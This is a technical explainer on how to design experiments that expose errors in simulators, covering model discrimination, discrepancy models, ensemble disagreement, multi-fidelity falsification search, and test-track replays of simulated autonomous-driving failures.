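Routine validation often avoids the experiments most likely to prove a model wrong. Testers tend to measure where it is cheap, safe or typical, and developers have usually tuned the model to those same conditions. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop that uses a model of demand to order its stock. If the shop sells out, its records don't show whether customers would have bought more. To find out, the shop has to try a larger order,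 and if the model was right, the extra stock goes to waste. Testing away from normal conditions carries a similar risk of waste.

Testers also can't rely on replaying only the failures a simulator predicts. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) checked 120 simulator predictions on a physical robot. Of the 61 predicted failures, 58 were real, but the robot also failed in 28 of the 59 cases predicted to be safe.

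### Two models of friction

Suppose the car's designers now want it to drive at up to 30 m/s. Their model uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 at every speed. An engineer suspects that the coefficient falls steadily with speed, from 0.8 for a stop from 10 m/s to 0.6 for a stop from 30 m/s. At 10 m/s, both models predict a braking distance of 6.4 m. At 30 m/s, the designers' model predicts 57 m and the engineer's predicts 76 m.

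If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 m, one test at 30 m/s is enough to tell the models apart, because their predictions differ by more than nine standard deviations. Tests at 10 m/s can't distinguish them, however many are run, because both models predict the same result at that speed. The table shows how many tests at each speed provide as much evidence as one test at 30 m/s.

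| Speed | Difference between predictions | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0 | No number is enough |
| 15 m/s | 1.0 m | 400 |
| 20 m/s | 3.6 m | 28 |
| 25 m/s | 9.2 m | 5 |
| 30 m/s | 19.1 m | 1 |

The designers might respond to a 76 m stop by changing their constant from 0.8 to 0.6, which would explain that result perfectly. To refute every constant value, testers need a second speed. Atkinson and Fedorov published a rule for this kind of problem in 1975, now called T-optimality. Testers choose the inputs xᵢ, and the share wᵢ of tests at each, to maximise

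min over θ of Σ wᵢ (M₁(xᵢ) − M₂(xᵢ, θ))²

M₁ is a model with fixed values, here the one with falling friction. M₂ is the rival, and θ is its adjustable parameters, here the constant friction. The rule favours experiments in which even the best-fitting version of M₂ makes predictions far from M₁'s. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, prove that the best tests lie where that version's predictions differ most from M₁'s.

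For the car, a constant of about 0.63 keeps the largest error as small as possible, at 3.4 m, and that error occurs at both 19 m/s and 30 m/s. The best plan runs about five of every seven tests at 19 m/s and the other two at 30 m/s. Even the best split between 10 and 30 m/s needs about three times as many tests. Friction differs most between those two speeds, but a stop from 10 m/s is so short that the noise hides the effect of friction.

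Experiments designed to measure a parameter precisely can miss this error. Robotics researchers often choose test motions by their Fisher information, F, which measures how strongly the results depend on the unknown parameters. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) explains that they do this because the covariance of an unbiased estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, can't be smaller than F⁻¹. Braking distance is most sensitive to friction at high speed, so this approach would run every test of the car at 30 m/s. The tests would give a precise friction estimate of 0.6 but wouldn't show that friction varies. Fisher information is a good guide when the equations are right and only their constants are unknown.

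The best plan under the T-optimality rule depends on the parameter values in M₁, which testers have to guess. Dette and Titoff mention sequential and Bayesian versions of the rule that reduce this dependence. They also show that the plan often uses too few different inputs to estimate every parameter in the larger model. For example, tests at 19 and 30 m/s can't show whether friction falls steadily or drops suddenly at 25 m/s.

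Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control*, apply the idea to systems that respond to an input signal u over time. They fit both models to the existing data, then look for the signal that maximises

∫ [‖Y₁(u) − Y₂(u)‖² − C(u)] dt

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the models' predicted outputs and C is a penalty for unrealistic signals. They run the experiment with that signal, refit both models to the new data and repeat, so a poor first guess does less harm. In a laboratory experiment on light-sensitive proteins, the signal was the brightness of a light and the output was an electric current through the cell. The method succeeded in telling apart competing models of the current.

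This approach requires someone to think of a rival model. Yang, Chen and Wu (2025) object in *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* that methods based on candidate models need the true model to be among the candidates, which is often difficult and resource-intensive to ensure. This is a serious problem when trying to find the true model, but less serious when trying to refute one. If the engineer had wrongly guessed that friction falls to 0.5, the guess would still have led to a test at 30 m/s, and the measurement would still have contradicted the designers' model. A rival is no help only if it makes the same mistake as the model under the same conditions.

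### A statistical model of the error

Testers who can't think of a rival can treat the error itself as an unknown quantity and estimate it from past experiments. The standard method comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001). In a simplified form, it writes each measurement y as

y = M(x) + δ(x) + e

where δ(x) is the model's error for input x and e is measurement noise. Kennedy and O'Hagan describe δ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs usually have similar errors. After each experiment, it gives a best estimate m(x) and an uncertainty s(x) for the error at every input, including those that nobody has tested.

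Bayesian optimization can then choose the next experiment, for example by maximising m(x) + 2s(x), which is roughly the largest error still consistent with the data. Suppose the testers of the car expect errors of around 10 m that change gradually with speed, over a scale of about 10 m/s. Their first test, at 10 m/s, shows no error. The score is now about 4 m at 10 m/s, 16 m at 20 m/s and 20 m at 30 m/s. They therefore test at 30 m/s and find an error of 19 m, even though no one had suggested that friction might fall with speed. The score is then highest at about 24 m/s, where another test would help to show how far the error extends to lower speeds.

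However, the method depends on errors changing gradually. If testers applied it to different stretches of road, good results on either side of the slippery patch would lower the estimated uncertainty on the patch, and the method would steer them away from testing it. A neural simulator with irregular errors causes the same problem.

Testers should also keep the model's parameters fixed. Kennedy and O'Hagan's full method adjusts them while estimating δ, which is sensible for improving a model. But if the friction coefficient is free to change, it can absorb part of the error, and testers will underestimate the error of the model the designers plan to use.

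Another way to choose an experiment is by its expected information gain:

EIG(x) = average over possible results y of KL(p(θ | y, x) ‖ p(θ))

Here p(θ) describes what testers believe about the parameters before the experiment, and p(θ | y, x) describes what they would believe after seeing y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. This method has a weakness because testers must predict the possible results with the model they are testing. Yang and colleagues warn that if the model is wrong, the method can keep proposing similar experiments and collect poor data. To address this, they use each new result to train a neural network that corrects the model, then choose the next experiment with the corrected version. They tested this approach on simulated pollution, where they knew the true error.

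### Disagreement among fitted models

A third method is to train several models on the same data, usually from different random starting points, and to experiment where their predictions differ most. This is easy with neural networks, and it often works. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a world model for robots and found that disagreement correlated with prediction error at 0.605 overall and 0.419 within individual runs.

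The method can't detect an error that all the models share. Suppose there are J models whose errors have variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Then, on average:

disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

squared error of the models' average prediction = σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the first formula for AI systems that grade answers, but it also applies to world models. With five models and uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0), disagreement is 0.8σ² and the squared error is 0.2σ². With ρ = 0.9, disagreement drops to 0.08σ², so the predictions look ten times more certain, but the squared error more than quadruples to 0.92σ².

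This would happen with the car if testers fitted five constant-friction models to stops from low speed and got friction values between 0.79 and 0.81. All five models would predict a stop of 57 or 58 m from 30 m/s, but the car would need 76 m. *Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* (2026) used disagreement between models to choose new fluid simulations for training. Error fell along with disagreement, but in one case the models agreed on a wrong prediction.

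Disagreement can also become uninformative far from the training data, where testers need it most. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five models of a simulated running robot. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error when the robot's actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking for these models, but the same combined score did slightly worse than disagreement alone on two other kinds of model.

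Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a more worrying pattern in the type of latent world model used by Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning systems. They started 50-step predictions from unusual states in four simulated tasks. Disagreement between the models was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. They attribute this to the predictions drifting towards situations familiar from training, where the models agree, even though the real robot would be somewhere else. The models also overestimated the rewards, so a planner might prefer these false predictions.

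Disagreement is therefore better for deciding what to test first than what to leave untested. *Wrong Together* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about simulated users, which stand in for people in surveys and trials. Sending the comparisons with the most disagreement to real people reduced the share of wrong answers among the rest. But about half of the remaining comparisons stayed unresolved, no matter how many the researchers sent. Testers should save some experiments for cases where the models agree, especially cases the safety claim depends on.

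### An error that a standard benchmark had hidden

Simulations of nuclear reactors rely on libraries of data about how neutrons interact with atoms. *EUCLID Project Summary* (Hutchinson, Neudecker and Little, 2024) describes a disagreement between two major libraries over plutonium-239. Both predict the result of a standard plutonium benchmark, Jezebel, equally well, but the shares of that result that come from individual reactions, such as fission and scattering, differ greatly between them. At least one library must therefore contain errors that cancel out in Jezebel. Repeating the benchmark couldn't reveal these errors, and they might not cancel out elsewhere.

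The EUCLID team at Los Alamos National Laboratory used Bayesian optimization to design an experiment that would. They scored each design by

log det Σ − log det Σ′

where Σ and Σ′ are the covariance matrices of the nuclear data before and after the experiment. A high score means that the experiment would leave less room for errors to cancel. This rule reduces the uncertainty in the data as a whole, whereas T-optimality would have looked for the largest gap between the two libraries.

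The search led to two arrangements of plutonium plates, containing 41 kg and 109 kg of plutonium, which the team tested over seven weeks in 2022 and 2023. Before the experiment, uncertainty in the nuclear data made the prediction for Jezebel's neutron multiplication factor uncertain by 919 parts in 100,000. The new measurements cut this to 342. *AI can help scientists get the nuclear data they need* (Hutterer, 2025) reports that the measurements also showed that one quantity related to scattering had been overestimated by more than 10%.

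The choice of measurement mattered as much as the choice of arrangement. For the smaller arrangement, measuring the multiplication factor reduced the uncertainty about the two main kinds of scattering by only about 5%. Measuring the energies of escaping neutrons reduced it by 14% for one kind and 16% for the other. For the larger arrangement, the same energy measurement reduced the uncertainty by only about 2%.

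After the team adjusted the data, the prediction for Jezebel got slightly worse: its error grew from 44 to 121 parts in 100,000. The new error is still well within the uncertainty, and the increase would be expected if some of the earlier agreement came from errors cancelling out. The project had no comparison group of ordinary experiments, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the optimized design.

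### Experiments that are too dangerous to run

The most informative experiment may also be the most dangerous, but testers can often remove the danger without changing the physics. A braking test at 30 m/s needs only a long, empty track. The EUCLID team brought the plutonium together by remote control, ran the experiment at such low power that it needed no cooling system, and limited how far the reaction could go past the self-sustaining point.

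Testers can also approach the dangerous condition gradually. If they don't want to start at 30 m/s, they can look for the same error at 20 m/s, where they need 28 tests to get the same evidence. Safe Bayesian optimization automates this approach by trying only inputs that its statistical model predicts are safe and extending the range as results come in. *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2025), which tuned the controller of a real test vehicle, recommends this method for future work to avoid unsafe settings.

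The limits on such an experiment should be set independently of the model under test. Parikh and colleagues, for example, cap the loss from an experiment, but they calculate that loss with the simulator they are trying to correct. This may be acceptable for a vending machine, but if friction does fall, a run-off area based on the car's predicted 57 m stop would be 19 m too short.

If testers can't run the real scenario at all, they need a stand-in that would expose the same error. Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest (2023), in *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest*, choose it by minimising

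‖H(x) − H(x_real)‖ over the experiments x that a laboratory can run, where H(x) = E[∇q ∇qᵀ]

Here q is the quantity the model has to predict, and ∇q describes how strongly q depends on each input and parameter. E is an average over the uncertain parameters. The best stand-in for the real scenario is the experiment whose outcome depends on the same inputs and parameters to about the same degree.

They tried this on a model that predicts how high a small projectile will rise when launched at 100 m/s. The model underestimates air resistance. The imaginary laboratory could launch only larger, heavier projectiles, and its "measurements" came from a more detailed simulation.

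| Scenario | Launch speed | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional stand-in, with the same Reynolds number as the real launch | 20 m/s | Under 0.5 m |
| Stand-in chosen by the formula | 100 m/s | 280 to 310 m |
| Real launch | 100 m/s | 80 to 110 m |

Air resistance hardly affected the heavy, slow projectile in the conventional test, so the model would probably have passed. The chosen test exposed the fault, although the model's error was about three times as large as in the real launch. A stand-in test can therefore show that a model is wrong without showing how large its error will be in use.

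The formula also uses the model to determine which factors matter, so if the model left out wind, wind would not affect the choice of stand-in. If testers can't find a convincing stand-in, designers can restrict the system to conditions that testers have checked, for example by capping the car's speed at the highest they have tested.

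## Divide tests among simulators, hardware and field trials

Even a well-chosen physical experiment costs far more than a simulation, so testers must decide how many of each to run. They usually start at the lowest level of fidelity, where the test setting least resembles the real one, and work upwards. They can afford thousands of tests at the lowest level, but some errors appear only at the highest.

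### From a formula to a real road

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes three standard levels. Model-in-the-loop testing checks a mathematical model of the controller in a simulated world. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real control software there, and hardware-in-the-loop testing connects physical hardware to the simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, add vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which a real vehicle reacts to partly or fully virtual surroundings. For the braking car, the levels might look like this:

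| Level | What is real | Errors that can first appear |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing | Bad logic, such as braking too late |
| Detailed simulation | Nothing | Trouble with sensor noise, tyres or suspension |
| Software-in-the-loop | The braking software | Programming errors, commands in the wrong order |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software, its computer and perhaps the brake unit | Processing delays, limits on how fast the brakes act |
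| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car, on a test track | Skids, vibration, overheated brakes |
| Field trial | Everything | Unexpected road surfaces, weather and human behaviour |

The slippery patch appears only in the last row. At every lower level, the friction comes from the designers' model or from a dry test track, so in a hardware-in-the-loop test with a real brake unit, the simulated car would still stop in 25.5 m.

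Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. They warn that a level's name doesn't show which parts of a test are real, so they classify six parts separately: the road and its conditions, other road users, sensing, the car's estimate of its position, the car's mechanics, and its computer and software. This describes a test better than a single label does, because a pure simulation with measured friction could be more useful for the braking claim than a hardware test with a crude road model.

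Research on drones shows what the higher levels can add. Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023), in *HIFuzz*, tested a drone system for emergency work with 700 fully simulated flights, 29 flights in which people controlled simulated drones, and one real flight. They chose the 29 in about an hour by grouping the simulated results into nine clusters and picking typical failures and borderline cases. In three of the 29 flights, the pilot pressed the switch that stops the motors. One drone landed, one flew back to its launch point, and the third crashed after the pilot's command conflicted with the autopilot's.

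The same drones had a bug that appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the system, ran 11,160 simulated flights in 248 hours, or about 80 seconds each. It found a timing error in how the drone's software handed control to a pilot. The software always ignored a pilot's command to take over in the first second of take-off. Between one and five seconds, it ignored the command in 65% of runs, and after that it always accepted it.

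Real flights confirmed this error, but each flight needed a pilot and a computer operator, and one drone nearly crashed. A control fault in a field trial can destroy most of a drone, so *Hardware In The Loop Simulator in UAV Rapid Development Life Cycle* (2008) recommends hardware-in-the-loop simulation to limit the damage.

### How multi-fidelity search picks the next test

Instead of choosing by hand which simulated results to check, testers can use multi-fidelity search, in which a program chooses both the next input and the level at which to test it. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, used it to find failures of trained controllers. With two levels, it works as follows:

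1. The program tests some inputs at both levels.
2. It fits a statistical model that links the robustness values at the two levels:

   f_high(x) = η f_low(x) + g(x)

3. For each possible input and level, it estimates how much a test would reduce the uncertainty about which input has the lowest robustness value at the high level. It divides this by the cost of the test.
4. It runs the test with the highest result, updates the statistical model and returns to step 3.

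The constant η scales the low-level value, and g is a Gaussian process that describes the remaining difference. Kennedy and O'Hagan use nearly the same equation for a model's error. The search therefore also produces a rough estimate of the low-level simulator's errors, though mostly around the inputs where the search predicts failures.

Suppose a simulation uses 1 unit of the test budget and a hardware run uses 50. The program estimates that the next simulation would yield 0.02 bits of information and the next hardware run 0.5 bits. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The simulation would yield 0.02 bits per unit of budget and the hardware run only 0.01, so the program runs the simulation. After many simulations, the next one might yield only 0.005 bits, because most of the remaining uncertainty is in g. The program then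 switches to hardware.

Shahrooei and colleagues tried this on three simulated control tasks, assuming that a detailed run took five times as much computation as a less detailed one. The method used 10% to 24% fewer detailed runs on average than ordinary Bayesian optimization in the detailed simulator. For the same total number of runs, that reduces computation by about 8% to 19%. However, on a spacecraft landing task, the ordinary search found more severe failures on average.

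In a follow-up, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024), they estimated the relative costs from running time and from how similar the simulators' outputs were. They tested versions with two and three levels, and the ranges in the last column cover both:

| Task | Cost of a detailed run, relative to the cheapest | Saving per confirmed failure |
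|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 20.8 | 32–50% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 4.5 | 65–69% |
| Driving on a highway | 14.5 | 18–26% |
| Merging on a highway | 2.6 | 3–58% |
| Driving round a roundabout | 27.2 | 61–70% |

A simulator's usefulness depended on its accuracy as well as on how little computation it needed. The simpler spacecraft simulator saved a lot of computation because its results were close to the detailed simulator's, even though the detailed one needed only 4.5 times as much. In the merging task, adding a third level of simulator detail greatly changed the saving, because the program then ran half of its tests in the most detailed simulator, up from 8%.

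The savings are per unit of simulation effort, and for the same number of tests, the ordinary search found more confirmed failures in four of the five tasks. All the levels were simulators, and some differed more in difficulty than in realism. For example, the "detailed" cart simulator pushed the cart twice as hard as the low-fidelity one. Differences between a simulator and a real road may be much harder to describe with a constant and a smooth correction, so the savings might not carry over to road tests.

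### Start the detailed search from a cheap failure

A simpler approach is to find a failure in a low-fidelity simulator and start a search from it in a high-fidelity one. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) did this for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They first ran adaptive stress testing in the low-fidelity simulator until it produced a collision.

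They then used the backward algorithm, which takes a failure found in the simpler simulation and starts the detailed simulation ten steps before its end. A collision is already close at that point, and the algorithm trains the agent to cause one from there. After each success, it moves the starting point back four steps, until the agent can cause a collision from the beginning. If five starting points in a row produce no collision, the algorithm rejects the original failure as a false alarm. Most of these attempts are short, so rejecting a false alarm often takes little computation.

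The table compares the number of simulation steps with those of a search that used only the detailed simulator:

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Detailed steps after a cheap failure | Detailed steps without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, in steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Positions and speeds, rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
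| Tracking, with no filter to smooth the car's measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Perception, with no model of the laser sensor | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

Whether this saves money depends on how much less a cheap step costs than a detailed one. In the tracking case, Koren and colleagues used 112,000 cheap steps to save 26,200 detailed ones, so the method saves money only if a detailed step costs more than about 4.3 times as much as a cheap one. In the perception case, it would have saved money even if both had cost the same.

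Reusing the neural network trained in the less detailed simulator could further reduce the number of steps needed in the detailed one. In the tracking case, it cut the number to 2,750. But in some other attempts, the reused network never found a failure and a new one did. The researchers recommend trying the old network first and training a new one if it finds no failure.

They also tried the method on DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from Nvidia, and found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a typical search that doesn't start from a failure found in a low-fidelity simulator would need 44,800 steps and take about 110 hours.

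### False alarms and missed failures

A cheap simulator can produce a failure that doesn't happen at a higher level, or miss one that does. The first error is a false alarm, which costs money to check and may lead engineers to waste time trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist. But it can also refute a claim about the simulator. In the 2026 drone study, researchers tried to reproduce six simulated failures in the field, and two didn't recur. Both involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, so the researchers learned that their simulation of it was unreliable.

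A missed failure is more dangerous because a search guided by the low-fidelity simulator will never propose it. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in the high-fidelity simulator may have no close counterpart in the low-fidelity one, and that starting from low-fidelity failures could make them harder to find. Multi-fidelity search is less restricted because it can test an input at high fidelity wherever g is uncertain, but good results nearby can still lead it to skip a narrow fault such as the slippery patch.

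Simple simulators that take little compute can miss most of the failures that a detailed simulator finds. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The simple simulator reproduced 11% of the detailed simulator's failures for one driving system and 25% for the other. In a scenario where another car cuts in, a search that used only the simple simulator ran about 3,700 tests without finding any failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. A search in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests.

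Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether two simulators would give the same verdict on a scenario. Their tool, SimFusion, uses the faster simulator when the classifier is confident that they will agree, and the more detailed one otherwise. In the same running time, it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search in the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. However, it found only 17% to 22% more than a version that chose between the simulators at random. Much of the gain therefore probably came from using both simulators rather than from how SimFusion chose between them.

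The researchers also used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed one and that SimFusion had never tried in the detailed one. In this sample, 20% of the scenarios failed for one driving system and 16% for the other. SimFusion is therefore a good way to find more failures, but testers shouldn't treat its passes as evidence of safety.

### A budget of 10,000 units

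Suppose a simulation uses 1 unit of a test budget, a hardware run uses 50 and a field trial uses 1,000. A budget of 10,000 units could cover 3,000 simulations, 60 hardware runs and four field trials.

The car has ten distinct faults, and we first assume that the simulator can reproduce them all. The simulated search finds the ten faults and 22 false alarms. If one hardware run is enough to check each candidate, the testers need 32 runs, or 1,600 units. The false alarms account for 1,100 of these, which is 11% of the budget.

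Now suppose two of the ten real faults never appear in the simulator. The search returns 30 candidates, of which eight are real. Checking them takes 30 hardware runs, which leaves the testers 1,500 units. If they spend these on more simulations, they will still find only eight faults.

They can instead use the 30 spare hardware runs on inputs chosen without the simulator's results. If a hidden fault affects 5% of valid inputs and can appear on hardware, the chance that 30 random runs find it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

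| Use of the spare 1,500 units | Simulations | Hardware checks | Independent hardware runs | Expected faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More simulations | 4,500 | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| Independent search on hardware | 3,000 | 30 | 30 | 9.6 |

Random runs are much less likely to find rarer faults. If a hidden fault affected only 1% of inputs, 30 random runs would have a 26% chance of finding it. The testers would do better to use a rival model or a statistical model of the error to choose some of the runs, as long as the choice doesn't depend on where the simulator predicts failures.

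The random runs are still useful because they show how far to trust the simulator. If the testers also simulate those 30 inputs, they can count how many pass in simulation but fail on hardware. Two hidden faults that each affect 5% of inputs should produce about three such failures. If the testers find ten, the simulator is missing much more than they assumed, and they should move money from simulation to hardware.

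Random tests can also help estimate average performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulations to calculate a confidence interval for a robot's average real performance. The method assumes that the real environments are a random sample, so testers can't simply add trials they chose because they expected a failure.

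Four field trials are too few for a random search. If a fault appears only on real roads and affects 5% of inputs, four random trials have a 19% chance of finding it. The testers might therefore use two trials to confirm the most serious failures found in hardware tests, and two for conditions that simulators and hardware tests represent poorly, such as unfamiliar road surfaces.

They should also repeat the manoeuvre within each trial if travel and preparation account for most of the cost. A fault like the drones' take-off bug, which appears one time in seven, would have a 54% chance of being missed in four trials with one attempt each. Making five attempts per trial would reduce that chance to about 5%.

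## Reproduce simulated failures on a test track

On a test track, testers can stage a simulated failure with a real car and a dummy pedestrian. The replay shows whether the car really has the fault, and also how far the simulator's prediction was from what happened. It takes five steps:

1. Select cases from the simulation, including safe ones.
2. Match the starting conditions on the track, and record the conditions that actually occurred.
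3. Run each case several times.
4. Rerun the simulator with the recorded conditions, and align its trajectories with the real ones.
5. Compute the gap between them, and compare it with the differences between repeated simulations.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) worked through these steps with a full-size car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Their driving software dates from January 2019, so the failure rates are weak evidence about today's self-driving cars, but the difficulties they had with the replay are still relevant.

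### A pedestrian who hesitates

In the study's scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then carries on. The researchers described it in Scenic, a programming language for defining a family of scenes and the probability of each. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 m before stopping, and waited 1 to 3 seconds, with every value in each range equally likely.

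VerifAI, an open-source testing toolkit, sampled values at random from the Scenic program, although it can also use optimizers. It ran each case in a simulator and calculated the case's robustness value. The car's centre was required to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's centre at all times. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases broke this requirement.

The team used laser scans and photographs to build a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, in the LGSVL simulator. Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, drove the car both in simulation and on the track. On the track, the car was a Lincoln MKZ, and the pedestrian was a jointed dummy on a platform that a motor pulled across the road.

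Fremont and colleagues picked seven cases to replay. Two were unsafe in simulation. Three were marginal, meaning they were safe but had inputs similar to those of unsafe cases. The other two were safe, as were the cases with similar inputs. They left out another group of failures with long starting delays because the track equipment would have had trouble reproducing them.

Matching the starting conditions was difficult. The team wanted the dummy to start moving when the car came within a certain distance, but the platform had no such trigger. They rewrote the scenario to use a time delay instead, and an operator released the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. Setup took about eight people half a day, and around 25 runs took another half day.

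### What recurred on the track

The seven cases produced 23 track runs. The table gives the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian:

| Case | In simulation | On the track, range | On the track, average | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 3.63 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 2.38 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 7.55 m | 0 of 2 |
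| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 8.46 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 4.68 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 6.38 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 7.68 m | 0 of 2 |

In one run of the first unsafe case, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. Two other runs were safe. If the team had run the case only once, they would have had an even chance of dismissing a real collision risk as a false alarm.

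The simulator's verdict held up as follows, with exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's counts:

| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Same verdict on the track | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 24–91% |
| Safe or marginal | 15 | 14 (93.3%) | 68–99.8% |

Fremont and colleagues conclude that simulation is an effective way to choose track tests. That seems right, since only 2% of random draws from the scenario were unsafe in simulation, while the chosen failures were unsafe on the track more than half the time. But these rates are very uncertain, and their intervals treat every run as independent even though the eight unsafe runs came from only two cases. If we count cases instead, both unsafe cases failed at least once on the track, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 16%.

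The simulated distance was a poor predictor of which safe cases would go wrong on the track. Only the third marginal case did, and it had the second-largest clearance of the seven in simulation.

The researchers replayed the recorded data and worked out likely causes for the six unsafe runs. In four, the software kept switching between giving way and going ahead. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision happened after the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

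### Measuring the gap between two trajectories

Part of the disagreement came from the replay itself, because an operator with a countdown timer can't release a dummy at exactly the right moment. To remove this source of disagreement, Fremont and colleagues extracted the pedestrian's actual timing and movement from the four track runs with accurate position data, put them into the simulator and ran each case five more times.

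They then compared the car's trajectories using the Skorokhod metric. An alignment stretches one trajectory's time axis to match it to the other, and its score is the larger of two numbers, the largest time shift in seconds and the largest remaining gap in metres. The Skorokhod distance is the lowest score of any alignment.

Suppose a simulated car drives 9 m at 3 m/s and stops, and the real car does the same but sets off one second late:

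| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 0 m | 3 m | 6 m | 9 m | 9 m |
| Real car | 0 m | 0 m | 3 m | 6 m | 9 m |

The cars are 3 m apart for much of the run when compared at the same times. Shifting the time axis by s seconds leaves a gap of 3(1 − s) metres while they are moving. A shift of a full second would close the gap, but the shift itself would count as a distance of 1. The distance is smallest when the shift and the gap are numerically equal, so s = 3(1 − s), which gives s = 0.75 and a Skorokhod distance of 0.75.

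The researchers also used dynamic time warping, which averages the gaps that remain after alignment and ignores the time shift, so it gives a distance of zero here. That is misleading if a pedestrian is crossing, because a car 3 m from its predicted position could hit someone it was supposed to miss. Testers should therefore compare the smallest clearance as well as the shape of the path.

The average Skorokhod distances between the track runs and their new simulations ranged from 5.05 to 10.88, and the largest was for the run that ended in the collision. These distances were all larger than the average distances among repeated simulations of each run, which ranged from 1.11 to 3.67.

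A gap of that size rules out any guarantee, because even the safest of the seven cases cleared the 2.5 m limit by only 3.45 m in simulation, and a 5 m deviation could exceed that margin. Fremont and colleagues accept that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

The team lists several possible causes of the remaining gap but did not measure how much each contributed. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The simulated laser scanner produced fewer points than the real one, and the camera images were synthetic. Apollo also ran on different computers in the two settings, which could change its timing. The team also had to move the simulated car's starting position slightly because Apollo would not drive from the real one.

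The simulator was deterministic, so the spread among identical simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The researchers suggest that cases with a small spread are more likely to reproduce on a track, and that a large spread may indicate that the driving software is too sensitive.

### Why the worst simulated cases look milder in reality

A search keeps the cases with the lowest simulated clearance. Some of those cases are dangerous, and others were kept because the simulator underestimated their clearance. That error is absent on the track, so the selected cases have more clearance there on average than in simulation, even if the simulator has no overall bias.

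Suppose the real clearance varies between cases with an average of 6 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. The simulator adds an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 m, and both follow a normal distribution. For a case with a simulated clearance of 2 m, the expected real clearance is

6 + 2² / (2² + 1²) × (2 − 6) = 2.8 m

This case breaks the 2.5 m requirement in simulation, but on average it would meet the requirement on the track. Real clearances of 3 m are more common than real clearances of 1 m, so a simulated clearance of 2 m is more often an underestimate of 3 m than an overestimate of 1 m. Large simulated clearances, in contrast, tend to be overestimates. A case with a simulated clearance of 10 m has an expected real clearance of only 9.2 m.

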